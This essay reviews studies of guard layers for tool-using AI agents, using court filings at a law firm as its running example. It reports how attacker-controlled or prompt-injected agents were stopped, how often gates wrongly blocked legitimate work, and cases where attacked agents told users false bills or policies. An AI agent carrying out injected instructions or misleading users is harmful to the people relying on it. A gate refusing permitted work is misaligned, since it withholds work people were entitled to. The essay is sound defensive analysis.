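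Sapien, a system from Google, writes a new policy for every task. As Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sapien*, a language model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It then produces a policy that lists the permitted sequences of tool calls. For the sanctions motion, a simplified policy might be:

```
read_matter_register . read_docket . file_motion(case = the case in the register)
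```

The dots mean "followed by". The agent cannot file before it has read the docket, and it can file only in the case the register returned. Because the policy exists before the agent opens any outside document, text in an opponent's email cannot change it.

To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent, then analysed whether a policy would permit any sequence of tool calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62% to 85%, about twice as many as a simple list of permitted tools. The policies lowered the agents' task completion rate by only a few percentage points.

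This is a demanding standard, and an attack that the policy does not rule out may still fail in practice. But a policy that does not rule out 15% to 38% of attacks is too loose to be the only protection for court filings. Sapien also depends on a clear request. If an associate asks the agent to "handle the filings", the resulting policy will be broad and may permit harmful actions. Tiffany and colleagues suggest adding a separate confirmation step after Sapien for high-stakes actions. In a law firm, Sapien could narrow what the agent attempts, and the gate would still check each filing against the firm's records.

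### Refusing attacks and honest work alike

The clearest evidence of over-blocking comes from Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*. LEANGUARD is a gate whose rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It has three kinds of rule. A permit allows a class of actions, a requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition blocks an action whatever else is true. In symbols,

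allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurred)

where ∧ means "and". The last condition makes the gate fail closed, since missing or malformed data counts as an error. Sankar and colleagues proved that the software applies the rules exactly as their formal definition says. The proof does not show that the rules are right. An AI tool drafted the rules for the customer-service tasks, and people corrected them by hand.

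Task success was only slightly lower with LEANGUARD on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. In 1,390 runs without it, five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes. With it, they made none, again because it is designed to block them. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when refusals came with an explanation, which could be chance. Without explanations, it fell to 68.9%, which is probably a real drop.

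The explanations also reduced wasted effort, as blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents were more likely to meet the missing requirement and retry successfully, but they did so for only 9.1% of the actions that LEANGUARD refused, compared with 5.5% without explanations. Many of the refused actions were forbidden outright, so no correction would have made them allowed.

The results on DTap, the test platform that includes a simulated law firm, were very different. Sankar and colleagues ran each task from the same starting state with and without LEANGUARD. The agents' settings involved no randomness, so the two runs should be identical up to the first call that LEANGUARD stopped. Among the pairs that did match exactly, they found a stopped call in 2,596 of 3,577 attack runs (72.6%) and 1,419 of 1,862 benign runs (76.2%), so LEANGUARD would have interrupted benign work slightly more often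 than attacks. These counts exclude the medical tasks, where LEANGUARD blocked patient registration and caused most later steps to fail.

The 76.2% may overstate over-blocking, because an agent can make a call that should be blocked even during a legitimate task. But agents also completed fewer benign tasks with LEANGUARD. In the same six areas, they completed 24.3% with it and 60.2% without it. Direct attacks, in which the person instructing the agent is the attacker, succeeded in 2.5% of runs with LEANGUARD and 59.9% without it.

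The main cause was the test setup. Sankar and colleagues let each session read the customer's records and public data but not change anything, and they supplied no reviewers or customer confirmations. LEANGUARD therefore had to refuse every booking, trade, email and case note, whether the customer or an attacker had asked for it. In the benign runs, 61.7% of the calls it stopped lacked authority or approval.

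The telecom results support this explanation. Honest requests in those tasks seldom required a change. Agents completed 75.3% of them with LEANGUARD and 75.1% without it, while the success rate of direct attacks still fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

A law firm could easily create the same problem by installing a gate before anyone had recorded the partners' approvals. The gate would block every filing, and its security statistics would look excellent. The firm would need to fill in the missing records, since the rules would be working as intended.

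Sankar and colleagues report separate results for legal tasks:

| Legal runs | Without LEANGUARD | With LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Benign tasks completed | 12 of 130 | 0 of 130 |
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 110 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Attacks through outside content that succeeded | 6 of 130 | 0 of 130 |

These results are very weak evidence about legal gates. The agents completed only 9.2% of the benign tasks even without LEANGUARD, so there was hardly any useful work for it to block. In four of the 12 tasks that changed from success to failure, LEANGUARD never intervened. The test covered only 92 of the 600 legal cases, because the other 508 needed another application. A gate that isn't permitted to approve any change will also stop every attack that requires a change.

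LEANGUARD could not stop harm that the agent caused without making a tool call that changed something. In all 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite it, the harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a wrong bill amount or a false statement of company policy. A legal gate has the same limit. It can block a premature filing but cannot stop the agent from telling an associate that the deadline is a week later than it is.

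### Stricter rules and fewer finished tasks

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, tested how the balance changes as rules become stricter. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls with simulated tools and no language model, altering 20% of the eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid and introducing faults such as timeouts. They ran each of five sets of rules 45 times, for 225 runs in total.

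| Rules | Violations prevented | Tasks completed | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Correct data types | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Plus lists of permitted and forbidden tools | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Plus limits on parameters, calls and cost | 59.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Plus approvals and removal of secrets from output | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The first three rows are identical because the violations involved permitted tools called with the wrong file path or web address. This supports checking the case number and the document as well as the function name.

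The rules in the last two rows also reduced the number of completed tasks, from 16 of 45 runs to 6 and then to 3. Even the strictest rules missed almost a third of the violations.

Blocking 6.7% of legitimate calls can do more damage than the figure suggests, because a task usually needs several calls. If a task has n steps and the gate wrongly blocks each with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of finishing without a wrong block is

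(1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.067 and n = 10, the chance is about 50%. Most legal filings need only one permit, so the effect would be smaller. For a settlement that needs three permits, for a signature, a payment and a dismissal, the chance would be about 81%.

The experiment probably overstates the loss for real agents because it uses recordings, which cannot adapt after a refusal, while a real agent can sometimes find a permitted way to finish. The low starting point of 35.6% also reflects the faults and unsafe calls that Sigdel and Baral added. The direction of the result is still credible, and it is a good reason to measure what new rules block.

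The study provides almost no evidence about the burden on reviewers, because the strictest rules required an average of 0.022 approvals per task, or roughly one request in all 45 runs.

### What these tests did not measure

Among these six papers, the only results from legal work come from the 92 legal cases in LEANGUARD's test. None of the papers reports results for filings with a real court or measures how often an agent acts in the wrong client's case. The closest evidence on that error is the research on patient mismatches in simulated medical records.

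The papers also leave out most of the consequences a firm would care about. They count a refused task as a failure regardless of how much it matters, though a lost appeal is far more serious than a refused baggage change. They do not measure how long a lawyer needs to answer an escalation, or whether the answer is right. Xu's experiments on crashes and lost replies cover what happens after approval, but they involved no lawyers or courts either.

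A firm therefore cannot take its own gate's miss rate or over-blocking rate from this research, but it can work out what different rates would mean.

### An example with 1,000 proposed filings

Suppose a firm's agent proposes 1,000 court filings in a year. Assume that 20 of them are wrong because they are premature, unauthorized or in the wrong case, and that the other 980 are legitimate. Assume also that the gate treats them as follows:

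- It allows 85% of the legitimate filings, escalates 10% and refuses 5%.
- It allows 10% of the wrong filings, escalates 30% and refuses 60%.

These percentages are invented. They give the following counts:

| | Legitimate | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 833 | 2 | 835 |
| Escalated | 98 | 6 | 104 |
| Refused | 49 | 12 | 61 |
| All | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%, and the over-blocking rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Of the 61 refusals, 49, or 80%, are mistakes, even though both rates sound tolerable. Lawyers who see those refusals may well conclude that the gate is broken and ask for a way around it.

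The reason is that legitimate filings vastly outnumber wrong ones. If L is the number of legitimate filings, W the number of wrong ones, o the over-blocking rate and r the share of wrong filings that the gate refuses, then

share of refusals that are mistaken = oL ÷ (oL + rW)

If half of the 1,000 filings were wrong, the same gate would refuse 25 legitimate filings and 300 wrong ones, and only 8% of its refusals would be mistaken. A gate's refusals can therefore look more accurate on a benchmark than they would be at a firm, because benchmarks often contain tasks that encourage agents to break the rules. If 20% of a gate's refusals were mistaken on a benchmark, the share could be far higher at a firm where nearly every filing is legitimate.

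The reviewers' load is moderate. If an escalation takes a lawyer ten minutes and someone spends five minutes on each refusal, the total is about 22 hours a year, in addition to the time lawyers spend approving the documents themselves. Over 250 working days, escalations and refusals would cause about two interruptions every three days.

The quality of the review is a bigger concern than the time it takes. Of the 104 escalations, 98 are legitimate, so a reviewer who approves everything will be right 94% of the time. Without the gate, all 20 wrong filings would reach the court. If reviewers catch four of the six that were escalated, four will reach the court, including the two that the gate allowed. If reviewers do as badly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they will catch about one, and seven will reach the court.

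Reducing over-blocking would help with both problems. The firm would have to cut its over-blocking rate to about 1.2% for at least half of its refusals to be correct. Better records would probably do more to reduce it than looser rules, because many of LEANGUARD's refusals came from missing authority.

The firm can estimate its own over-blocking rate before an agent files anything by running the gate on its lawyers' past filings, using the records as they stood at the time, and counting the legitimate filings the gate would have refused. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if the gate refuses none of 300 legitimate filings, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level.

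Past filings will contain too few errors to measure the gate's miss rate, so the firm has to make copies with deliberate errors, such as a wrong case number, an earlier date or an outdated draft, and count how many the gate allows. The result will apply only to the kinds of error the firm included.
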